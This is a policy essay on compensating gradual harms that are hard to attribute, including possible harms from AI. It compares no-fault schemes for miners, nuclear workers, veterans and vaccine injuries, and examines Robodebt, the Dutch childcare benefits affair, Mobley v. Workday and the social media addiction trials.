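GAO examined 205 claims that the Labor Department had approved and judged the medical evidence inadequate in 172 (84%). In 104 of these, officials had relied on a presumption based on years of work. Others rested on conflicting tests or, in seven cases, on statements from relatives and others about a dead miner's health. Some of these claimants surely had other diseases. The law counts any chronic lung disease arising from mining as black lung, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but smoking accounts for about four fifths of American deaths from that disease. Still, the 84% is not a rate of mistaken payments. GAO assumed that medical tests for black lung were highly reliable, and Congress had created the presumptions because it doubted that they were.

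Congress ended the 15-year presumption for claims filed from 1982 on and restored it in 2010. Miners with similar lung disease therefore got different decisions depending on when they applied. GAO's *Black Lung Program* (1990) found that about 90% of the Labor Department's approvals through 1988 came from claims that predated its stricter medical standards of spring 1980. Lower dust levels and healthier miners explain part of the later drop in approvals.

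The scheme also excludes railroad workers, power station staff, people living near mines and women who became ill from washing their husbands' work clothes, though they breathed the same dust. Even for those who qualify, the process is slow and adversarial. In GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026), the median wait for a first decision was 0.7 years, and 40% of approvals were appealed, generally by the companies. A miner who loses the appeal may have to repay what he received in the meantime. If he wins and has no dependents, he gets $9,523 a year.

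### The British doubling test

Britain has listed industrial diseases since 1906, when the list had six entries, including anthrax and lead poisoning. Each entry now pairs a disease with a job or an exposure. Employees, but not the self-employed, can claim a weekly state benefit if they have the disease and had the matching job or exposure, without showing that anyone was careless. Officials normally presume that the work caused the disease.

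Ministers decide what goes on the list, on the advice of the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council, whose members include scientists, lawyers and representatives of employers and workers. By law, ministers can list a disease only if it is a risk of the job and not one that everybody runs, and if officials can attribute individual cases to the job with reasonable certainty. Attribution is easy for a disease with only one cause. For a disease with many causes, the council usually looks for consistent evidence that the job more than doubles the risk and is therefore the probable cause.

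Some American courts use the same threshold, but the parties have to argue over it in every case, while in Britain experts apply it once for a whole occupation. Britain added coal miners' bronchitis and emphysema to the list in 1993. Smoking also causes both diseases, so the council had to work out how much dust doubled the risk. The resulting rule required 20 years underground, which excluded a miner who had worked 18 years even if his lungs were as bad.

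The council's advice takes effect only if ministers adopt it. In 2014 the council recommended covering Dupuytren's contracture, a condition that permanently bends the fingers, in people who had used vibrating tools for years. Ministers did not do so until 2019.

### Nuclear workers and the 99% rule

The United States is far more generous to people who built its nuclear weapons. For decades the government had fought their claims while keeping records of their exposure secret. In 2000 Congress created a scheme that pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers whose cancer was "at least as likely as not" due to radiation at work. Officials reach that decision in four steps:

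1. The Labor Department confirms that the claimant worked at a listed site and later developed cancer.
2. A federal health institute reconstructs the dose, meaning that it estimates how much radiation reached the affected organ in each year. It uses badge readings and workplace records, and fills gaps with assumptions that favour the worker.
3. A computer program combines the dose with estimates of cancer risk, which come largely from studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Because dose and risk are both uncertain, it repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values and produces a range of probabilities of causation.
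4. Officials take the upper 99% credibility limit, the value that only 1% of the results exceed. If it reaches 50%, the worker is eligible.

The last step matters most. Merwin, Stewart and colleagues (2008), in *Implications of Claimant-Favorable Approaches Used in Dose and Probability of Causation Calculations*, calculated the smallest qualifying dose for a man born in 1936, exposed throughout the 1970s and diagnosed in 2000. For leukaemia, it is 114 millisieverts. At that dose, the best estimate of the probability that radiation caused his cancer is 21.9%, equivalent to a relative risk of 1.28. He would lose in most courts, but the scheme pays him because the upper limit of the estimate is 50%. The best estimates for other cancers are lower still.

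| Cancer | Dose needed (millisieverts) | Best estimate of the probability of causation | Upper 99% limit | Cancers due to radiation among 1,000 such workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 114 | 21.9% | 50% | 219 |
| Colon | 261 | 15.5% | 50% | 155 |
| Lung, never smoked | 160 | 11.8% | 50% | 118 |
| Stomach | 209 | 6.0% | 50% | 60 |

All 1,000 workers in each row would be paid. Uncertainty about a worker's dose also makes it easier to qualify, because it raises the upper limit of the estimated chance that radiation caused the cancer. If the institute knows the leukaemia patient's dose only roughly, he qualifies with a typical dose of 38 millisieverts and a best estimate of 13.2%. For a worker with several separate cancers, officials calculate the chance that radiation caused at least one. Two cancers at 30% and 40% give 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%, so he is eligible although neither cancer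 would have been enough alone.

Merwin and colleagues report that the scheme paid about 30% of claims, although radiation had probably caused at most one or two per cent of the workers' cancers. They go too far in saying there is essentially no chance that radiation caused a refused claimant's cancer. If the best estimate of that chance is 10% for each of 1,000 refused workers, and the estimate is accurate, radiation caused about 100 of their cancers. The researchers can partly answer this, because generous assumptions about dose make even the best estimates too high, but that would only reduce the number of wrongful refusals, not eliminate them.

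Harvey Reif's case shows how difficult the scheme can still be. He worked at three nuclear sites for nearly 15 years and later had 36 cancers. After eight dose reconstructions his result was 39.27%, and the Labor Department refused his latest claims. In *Reif v. Department of Labor*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set the refusal aside. Reif had found evidence of plutonium at one site, but officials had dismissed it because it did not prove that he was exposed. The judge held that they had a legal duty to help him develop the evidence, since the government probably held any records. The department had also misused the 39.27% figure to reject a separate claim, which required only that radiation be a significant factor in aggravating or contributing to his illness.

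When records are too poor for the institute to reconstruct a group of workers' doses, the government can place the group in a Special Exposure Cohort. According to the Department of Labor, a member who worked at the site for long enough and has one of 22 listed cancers may receive a presumption of causation. Missing records thus help the worker, which is the opposite of what usually happens in court. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to keep their logs. But the scheme is expensive. In 2019 the Department of Labor estimated its future payments at $26.7 billion.

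Few other exposures could support such calculations. In *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that radiation cancer was the only one of 106 occupational diseases on an international list with an established method for calculating the probability of causation. They also describe a South Korean hospital doctor who won compensation even though the upper limit of that probability was only 9.1%, because colleagues testified that they often worked without the badges that measure dose. A British scheme for nuclear workers had paid 156 of 1,496 claims. It makes partial payments when the probability is between 20% and 50%, much like the proportional damages Judge Posner wanted American courts to award.

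### Veterans and the burden of common diseases

From 1962 to 1971, American forces sprayed Vietnam with Agent Orange and other herbicides, some of them contaminated with dioxin, a toxic chemical. Few veterans could show how much they had been exposed to. Since 1991 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has presumed that anyone who served in Vietnam was exposed, and that the exposure caused any disease they have that is on a list. The 1991 Act required the VA to add a disease to the list when the credible evidence for an association was at least as strong as the evidence against it. No one had to show that the herbicides caused the disease or doubled the risk of it.

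The department added type 2 diabetes to the list in 2001 and ischaemic heart disease in 2010. Congress added high blood pressure in 2022, 51 years after the spraying ended, when many of the veterans who had it were already dead. All three conditions are common in older men, so the scheme must also pay many veterans who would have become ill anyway. For years, the department refused the presumption to sailors who had served off the coast without landing, until a court ruling and a new law changed this in 2019.

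Veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan had a similar problem with burn pits, where the military burned its waste in the open. The VA rejected more than three quarters of burn-pit claims between 2007 and 2020, often because veterans could not link their illnesses to the smoke. The PACT Act of 2022 presumes exposure for people who served in listed places and periods, and presumes a link to more than 20 conditions, from asthma to brain cancer. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Act to cost about $280 billion over ten years.

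### The vaccine injury table

The American vaccine injury programme is often suggested as a model for new technologies. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several companies out of the vaccine business. People must apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease it prevents, pays for the awards, which total more than $5 billion.

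The programme uses a table that lists an injury and a time window for each vaccine. Under the original table, if a child developed encephalopathy, a disorder of the brain, within three days of a whooping cough vaccine, the programme presumed that the vaccine was the cause unless the government proved otherwise. Officials narrowed that entry in 1995, after research cast doubt on the link. People whose injury is not in the table can still claim, but they have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

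A table like this works poorly for slow harms because it relies on a short interval between a vaccine and a reaction. The programme also gives claimants only three years from the first symptom, and in 2011 a federal appeals court refused to add a discovery rule. The claimant in that case, a doctor with multiple sclerosis, had her first symptom in 1997 but did not learn of a possible link to a vaccine until 2004, after the time limit had passed.

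### Proposals for an AI fund

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi 2020, first published in 2019) proposes AI guarantee schemes modelled partly on those that protect customers when a financial firm fails. The schemes would pay quickly when a lawsuit had little chance because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because suing would be too expensive or complicated. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money. Courts would still hear ordinary claims, with the schemes as a backup.

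This would solve only part of the radiologist's problem. People can already foresee that she might lose her skill, but she lacks proof that AI caused the loss. A fund that paid everyone who blamed AI for an illness would soon run out of money, so it would need its own rule for deciding cause.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* surveys several models without recommending a particular design. One is the no-fault programme run during the pandemic by Covax, the international vaccine-sharing effort, which covered people even in countries without working courts. Another is American nuclear insurance, in which private insurers originally covered the first $50 million to $65 million of an accident and the federal government guaranteed a further amount. That arrangement could suit a sudden AI disaster, but it fits slow harm less well because insurers would have to agree on which year's policy covered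 a gradual injury.

### What an AI table would list

An entry in an AI table would need to specify a type of use, a minimum duration and a harm that doctors or examiners can measure. An entry for radiologists might cover those who read scans with AI daily for ten years and then scored below the certification standard on a test without it. Current research could not justify that entry under any of these schemes, because the longer colonoscopy studies found no lasting loss of skill. An entry for chatbots and depression would also lack evidence, and would be hard to justify because depression is so common.

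Better studies would not settle which claims to compensate, because each scheme would treat the same result differently. Suppose 150 in every 10,000 heavy chatbot users become depressed each year, 50 of them because of the chatbot. The relative risk is 1.5, with an upper 99% limit of 2.2.

| Scheme whose test the fund copies | What the test requires | Result for the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| British prescribed diseases | Relative risk above 2 | Nobody is paid |
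| British nuclear workers | Best estimate of at least 20% | All receive part of an award |
| US nuclear weapons workers | Upper 99% limit of at least 50% | All receive a full award |
| Agent Orange | Evidence for an association at least equal to the evidence against | Probably all qualify |

Under the American nuclear rule, compensation oddly depends on how precise the studies are. If a larger study confirmed the relative risk of 1.5 but narrowed the upper limit to 1.9, the upper limit for the probability of causation would fall from 55% to 47%, and the fund would stop paying anyone. When a technology is new and studies are small, the rule could require the fund to pay almost any claim. That may be fair to workers whose own government hid the records, but it is a poor basis for a permanent tax on an industry.

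A presumption also costs much more when the illness is common. If 10 million people used chatbots this heavily, 150,000 would become depressed each year, 50,000 of them because of the chatbot. Paying $20,000 to all 150,000 would cost $3 billion, or $300 per user, to compensate for $1 billion of harm from the chatbot. With a relative risk of only 1.1, the fund would spend $11 for every dollar of such harm. Compensating coal miners accurately was cheaper, at least for black lung in the strict medical sense, because people who have never worked with coal do not get it. An AI fund could limit the waste by paying in proportion to the probability of causation, as the British nuclear scheme roughly does.

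### Who would decide and who would pay

An expert council on the British model seems the best choice to write the list, provided that ministers had to answer its advice by a deadline. Politics did a great deal to shape the American schemes. Miners could strike, and veterans have powerful organizations and public sympathy. People whose judgment has slowly declined are scattered and may not know that they belong to a group, so legislators would probably cover them last if they wrote the list.

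The money could come from a levy on AI companies' revenue. A charge per user would miss software that hospitals and employers buy, and a charge per unit of computing would fall on harmless uses as heavily as on risky ones. Either would be hard to collect from developers who give their models away. AI has one advantage over coal, which is that the industry is still growing. Congress did not tax coal for black lung until 1978, when generations of miners were already ill. An AI levy that started now could build reserves before most claims arrived, although nobody knows how large the reserves should be or whether there will be many valid claims.

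### Whether a fund would make companies careless

A flat levy gives a company no reason to make its product safer. The coal tax is the same for a clean underground mine as for a dusty one, apart from a cap based on price. Severe black lung has returned to central Appalachia at rates not seen since the early 1970s, despite half a century of compensation. The resurgence is only weak evidence against the fund, because miners now cut through more rock to reach thin seams of coal, and dust limits are supposed to protect them whoever pays the benefits.

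A fund could charge more to companies whose products led to more claims, as many insurers do. This would work badly for slow harms, because companies would pay years after the design decision and the fund would have to identify which product caused the harm. But where victims can't prove cause, lawsuits deter very little, so replacing them with modest payments would hardly make companies less careful.

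Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, from which researchers and regulators may learn about a danger. A fund that replaced lawsuits could end this. An AI fund should therefore leave people free to sue, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi intend, and deduct what it has paid them from any damages they win. Companies would probably resist paying the levy without the protection from most lawsuits that the vaccine programme gives manufacturers.

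*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* reports that critics object mainly to the use of public money, and less to paying without proof of fault. If taxpayers back the fund, AI companies keep their profits while the public covers their losses, and countries might compete to attract developers with weak rules. Public support for vaccine compensation is easier to justify because vaccines also protect people who never receive them, whereas a commercial chatbot offers no comparable benefit. The paper finds few scholars in favour of a fund fully underwritten by the state. The case for public funding is stronger when a government helped to create the risk or deployed the AI system itself, because it would then be paying for harm it helped to cause.

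## Automated decisions about money found wrong years later

Australia and the Netherlands have paid people for financial harm caused by their governments' own automated decisions. Officials demanded money that people did not owe, and some of those people later lost their homes or their health. Returning the money has been fairly simple, because government files show who paid what. Compensating people for what the debts did to their lives is taking much longer.

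### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. Its software, which did not use machine learning, compared the income people had declared to the benefits agency with the income employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but employers reported a total for a longer period. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the system divided this total evenly across the fortnights and counted any benefit above the resulting entitlement as a debt.

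Suppose a woman works for half the year without claiming benefits, then loses her job and claims them for the other half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year. To keep the numbers simple, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
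| Pay per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$100 |
| Alleged debt | A$0 | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay every fortnight, but the wrong one for people with casual or interrupted work, who are also the most likely to need benefits.

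Before Robodebt, officials who suspected an overpayment would usually ask the employer for payslips. Under the scheme, they wrote to the recipient instead, and used the averaged income figure if the recipient did not reply or could not produce payslips from years earlier. The law required the government to prove a debt, but in practice people had to disprove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

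### From one test case to two settlements

Community Legal Centres Australia points out that tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish these rulings and the government did not appeal them, so there was no public decision on whether averaging was lawful. When Madeleine Masterton took the question to the Federal Court in 2019, officials dropped her debt, which left the court with nothing to decide.

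Deanna Amato's case got further. The government had taken her tax refund to repay an alleged debt from her time as a student. It later backed down, but the case continued because she had claimed interest. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to show that she owed anything. This left the government with little defence against claims from other people whose alleged debts rested on averaged income.

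It settled a class action a year later. According to The Conversation, it agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. The claimants had relied largely on unjust enrichment, which requires someone to return money they had no right to take. This helped the claimants because they did not have to show that anyone had owed them a duty of care or been careless.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents, then examined the scheme. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the Commission's 2023 report found that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income, and that officials had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging was unlawful. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)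 reports that the first settlement did not take the Commission's evidence into account. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The court approved this in June 2026 for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of about A$3,800 each.

Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 onwards for individually assessed ones. Someone who received a false debt in 2015 may therefore wait thirteen years for an individually assessed payment.

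Robodebt's victims knew about their debts from the first letter, but many did not know that the calculation was unlawful. Under English law, that kind of ignorance gives no extra time to sue for an illness. But someone who paid money by mistake has six years to sue from when she could reasonably have discovered the mistake, and since 1998 English courts have applied this rule to mistakes about the law. Lord Reid could not extend this same exception to the steel dressers' lung disease. A person could therefore still be in time to recover the money but too late to claim for the depression that the debt caused.

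### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and can demand the money back later. From 2013 it used a machine learning model, trained on past applications, to score applications for the risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. A low income could raise a parent's score, and for some years lacking Dutch nationality could too. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

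It is hard to say how much of the harm the model caused, because it only selected people for checks. The authority then applied the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove she had paid a small share of the costs herself might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Officials also refused affordable repayment plans to parents they suspected of bad faith. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, which did not depend on the model. A parent who had to prove that she would not have owed the debt but for the model would often fail. The compensation scheme sensibly bases eligibility on whether the authority treated her wrongly instead.

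The pattern stayed hidden for years because each family saw only the demands it received. The national ombudsman criticized the treatment of a few hundred families in 2017, but the scale became clear only after journalists and members of parliament pressed for documents. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

Every parent whom the government recognizes as a victim gets at least €30,000 without having to prove a loss. Like a no-fault scheme, this overpays some people and underpays others, but it is quick. Parents with larger losses, such as a home, a business or their health, can ask for more. The government had finished nearly all the first assessments by the summer of 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). By then it had moved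 on to the larger losses.

A parent can claim by entering her losses on a government website or by telling her story to a foundation called SGH, which works out an amount from it. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the website can produce an offer in a month and the foundation takes three times as long, yet four in five parents choose the foundation. The foundation completes about 300 cases a month and needs to complete at least 675 if the government is to make every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027. At the current rate, it would finish about 4,500 cases in the fifteen months before that deadline, instead of the roughly 10,000 needed. In written questions titled *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the member of parliament Moinat cites a wait of 180 days before the foundation takes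 up a claim. The government now expects to miss its target, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

### Losses that follow from a debt

The most painful claims concern the more than a thousand children of affected parents whom the authorities took into care. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and found no sign that the affair had made child protection measures more likely. A court that looked only at relative risk would probably reject every such claim because of that result. But a comparison of averages could miss a small number of families for whom the debt was decisive, and a family's files might show that it was. An assessor has to read these files one at a time, which is a large part of why the work is slow.

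In November 2026 a court in The Hague went further than the compensation scheme by holding the state liable to the children of one affected mother. The authority had reclaimed benefits from her for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, partly by withholding other benefits, and each recovery made the next harder to pay. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains that the rules the authority had broken were meant to protect parents, so breaking them did not automatically make the state liable to children. The court instead relied on an unwritten duty of care, finding that the state could foresee that taking so much money for so long would put the family in serious need, and that it had not given enough weight to the children's interests.

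The ruling is useful for cases of slow harm because the court considered eight years of decisions together, any one of which might have looked too small to have injured a child. But the court called the case exceptional and did not extend its ruling to all children in the affair. It also lacked the information to decide what these children had lost, and it urged the two sides to settle.

### When the law presumes that the computer is right

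Robodebt's victims had to disprove a calculation, and people in Britain whom the Post Office accused of theft faced a similar burden in court. The Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which also did not use machine learning, showed false shortfalls at local branches. More than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 were reportedly based on Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025). Parliament quashed them in 2024.

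English law presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) confirms. Until 2000, according to a UK government press release, anyone relying on a computer document in a criminal case had to prove that the machine was working properly. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that a defendant can seldom rebut the current presumption without access to the system, which the accuser usually controls. This presumption helps the side that already has the evidence, unlike the miners' presumption, which helped the side that could not get it.

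Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a March 2026 proposal that courts admit disputed computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Ministers appeared to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. In a speech also published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish objected that this would leave the presumption in place, and he asked for changes in civil cases too. Those changes would matter to anyone suing an AI company who had to challenge the accuracy of the company's logs.

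### Why these victims could be paid

The Australian and Dutch victims had an obvious defendant in their own government, which could not go bankrupt or leave the market. It had also kept a record of every demand and payment, so in November 2025 Services Australia could notify eligible people of the new settlement by post, email or text message. A company that sells hiring software to thousands of employers may not know who the applicants were.

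Politics mattered as much as records. Ministers had to answer in parliament for their departments' actions, opposition parties wanted an inquiry, and the inquiries produced documents that individual claimants could hardly have obtained. A government can also decide to pay people who would lose in court. Even so, both schemes took a long time to stop. Inquiries are rare when private companies score credit, set prices or rank job applicants, and the people affected may never learn that a decision was made about them.

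If software raises a shopper's prices by 3% because it predicts she will pay them, she loses £12 a month on purchases of £400, or £1,440 over ten years. No single purchase is worth a lawsuit, and she has no reason to suspect anything unless she sees what other customers paid.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hidden decisions concerns job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, began applying in 2018 to employers that used Workday's software. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) puts the number of applications at 80 to 100, and all of them failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read the application.

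Mobley sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday did not employ him or decide to reject him, so he argues that it acted as an agent of the employers he applied to, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The court let the claims proceed in 2024, and in May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. More than 15,000 have done so.

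On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes that Mobley's lawyers want. To belong to the group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence of this for the great majority. Workday may be right, since each employer chooses which features to switch on. But applicants cannot see those settings, so they cannot find out whether the features were used on them without records from Workday and the employers.

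Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a poor comparison of exposed and unexposed people. They joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so rejections would dominate their accounts whether or not the software discriminated. A useful comparison would include all applicants and test whether older ones fared worse where the features were on. The claimants have not provided that either. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

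Workday has tested its software for bias, but Law360 reports that the judge ruled the results privileged as communications with lawyers, so the claimants cannot see them. The judge is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027, nine years after Mobley's first applications and before any court has decided whether the software harmed him.

### Each rejection has its own deadline

American workers usually have 180 or 300 days to file a discrimination charge, depending on the state. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that each refusal to hire is a separate act with its own deadline. Mobley filed his charge in June 2021, so rejections from before about August 2020 would normally be too late. The court had refused in *Urie* to treat each breath of dust as a separate wrong. An applicant whom software ranks a little lower every time suffers a harm that builds up in much the same way, but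 must challenge each rejection before its own deadline.

Congress has changed when the time limit starts for pay discrimination claims. Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tyre factory for almost twenty years before she learned from an anonymous note that men in the same job earned more. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that her time to bring a claim had started with each decision about her salary, although she could not have known what her colleagues were paid. In 2009 Congress passed a law under which every unequal pay cheque starts a new period. That is a good model for hidden financial harm, but it would not help rejected job applicants, who receive no pay cheques to restart the time limit.

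### Why negligence seldom covers lost money

Discrimination law also covers only certain kinds of unfairness. A woman may have a claim if software ranks her low because of her age. If it ranks her low because it misreads the layout of her CV, she has probably lost just as much, but she would have to sue in negligence, where courts are wary of claims for pure economic loss.

An English case shows what this means for scoring. Equifax, a credit reference agency, recorded a man called Smeaton as bankrupt for about four years after a court had cancelled his bankruptcy. He found out in 2006 when a bank turned him down, and he blamed the error for the failure of his business. In 2013 the Court of Appeal held that Equifax owed him no duty of care in negligence, and doubted that the error had caused his losses. Smeaton lost even though the mistake was obvious, he could name the company responsible,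 and he had a record of what it had written about him.

English law gives people more protection against careless job references. In 1994 the House of Lords held that an employer who carelessly writes an unfair reference can owe damages to a former employee who loses work because of it. A software ranking serves a similar purpose to a reference, and the harm to the applicant is just as foreseeable. But the judges relied heavily on the relationship between an employer and someone who had worked for it. An applicant has no such relationship with a software company she has never heard of, so a court would have to extend the rule to help her.

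### What notice and explanation would add

American credit law shows how notice can help. A lender that refuses someone credit must give her the main reasons, even when an algorithm made the decision. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender must also tell her which agency supplied it, and she can ask for a copy. She can sue over a violation of the credit reporting rules within two years of discovering it, but no later than five years after it occurred. This combination of notice and time limits is sensible for an error in a credit file, though five years may be too short if the error slightly lowers her score without ever causing a refusal.

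European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. New York State now requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and New York City requires employers to tell candidates when they use certain automated hiring tools.

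Such duties help most when a single important decision contains an error. An explanation of one low ranking would reveal little about a pattern that appears only across thousands of people. Notice can also hurt an applicant, because under a discovery rule a company could argue that her time to sue began with the first notice, even if she learned from it only that software had been involved and got nothing she could use as evidence. A fair rule would start the time limit only when she had enough information to see that the decision might be wrong.

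When losses are small and spread over many people, requiring companies to keep their scores, compare outcomes between groups, and give regulators the results would help more. A regulator can act even if no victim has noticed the harm, and some American states are already seeking money for consumers in their lawsuits against OpenAI, which a later section covers. If a regulator won, the records would also show whom to pay.

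## The social media addiction trials

Thousands of American families, along with school districts and most states, have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. They claim that the companies designed Instagram, YouTube and similar platforms to keep children scrolling, and that many of those children became depressed, anxious or unable to stop. These lawsuits are the first large test of how courts deal with gradual mental harm blamed on software design. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles oversees the cases in California's state courts, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal ones. Both courts use bellwether trials, in which a jury decides one case chosen from many similar ones to show how the rest may go.

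### Whether the science was ready for a jury

Before the first trial, the companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the claimants' experts on general causation. Without those experts, the claimants could hardly have shown that social media can cause mental illness. On 22 September 2025, she allowed ten of them to testify, at least in part. Her ruling, *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025), explains that a California judge must exclude expert opinions that are speculative or lack a reasonable basis, but must not choose between competing experts.

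Kuhl relied mainly on *Garner v. BNSF Railway Co.*, a 2024 appeal about a railroad worker who had breathed diesel exhaust and died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. An expert for the man's son estimated that such exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that it had probably contributed to the lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the expert's testimony because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeal court reversed, holding that the first victims of a new toxic substance should not be denied a trial just because researchers have not yet finished the studies that will eventually prove the link. Until then, an expert may use judgment to draw a conclusion from the available data, if scientists accept his method.

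This is a low bar. About 2% of Americans develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma in their lifetimes. Even if all the extra cancers were lymphomas, the usual formula would put the probability of causation at 16% or less. But *Garner* concerns only whether jurors may hear an expert's testimony, which they remain free to disbelieve.

The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases*, a 2023 appeal about a diabetes drug. A large randomized trial had found more hospital admissions for heart failure among patients who took the drug. The researchers had tested for many outcomes, so they warned that this one could be a false positive. The claimants' expert admitted that the result might be due to chance, yet concluded from that trial alone that the drug caused heart failure. He ignored studies of patients that had found no link, and relied on animal research that he was not qualified to assess. The appeal court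 also faulted how he applied six of Bradford Hill's nine considerations, and upheld the decision to exclude him.

The expert in *Garner* had few studies and reasoned from those he had, while the expert in *Onglyza* had several and ignored those that contradicted the expert's opinion. That difference would matter in a case about lost medical skill, where an expert who cited the Polish colonoscopy study but left out the Norwegian and Japanese ones would risk exclusion. If she instead explained why she gave the Polish study more weight than the others, her testimony would probably be admissible under *Garner*.

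Gary Goldfield, one of the experts Kuhl allowed, had reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and then applied Bradford Hill's considerations. The companies objected that he treated all mental harms and all platforms together. In 2023 a federal judge in New York had criticized experts for a similar approach in lawsuits claiming that paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism and ADHD. Kuhl thought that case was different because its claimants had two specific diagnoses, while the young people before her alleged a wide range of harms. Of Goldfield's opinions, she excluded only the one about what the companies knew or should have known about children's vulnerability.

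Her decision to let jurors hear Goldfield seems right, but the companies' scientific objection has some merit. Evidence that Instagram makes teenagers anxious does little to show whether YouTube causes eating disorders.

Much of the research is also correlational, and unhappy teenagers may simply use social media more. Goldfield cited a brain imaging study in which young people who checked their accounts often later responded more strongly to the prospect of likes. The checking came first, but the frequent checkers may already have differed from the others. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Experiments have found small effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to stay off Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and the adults became slightly happier.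 None of this gives a reliable relative risk for a child who uses these platforms for ten years, so the claimants needed a court that did not require one.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

The first claimant to reach a jury was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine, according to Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation*. She testified that by 13 she was suffering from depression, self-harm, social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, an obsession with imagined flaws in one's appearance (Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user*). Her use had started more than a decade before the trial, but time limits were not a serious obstacle because California's usual two-year limit does not start until a child turns 18. An adult who used a chatbot for as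 long would not have that protection.

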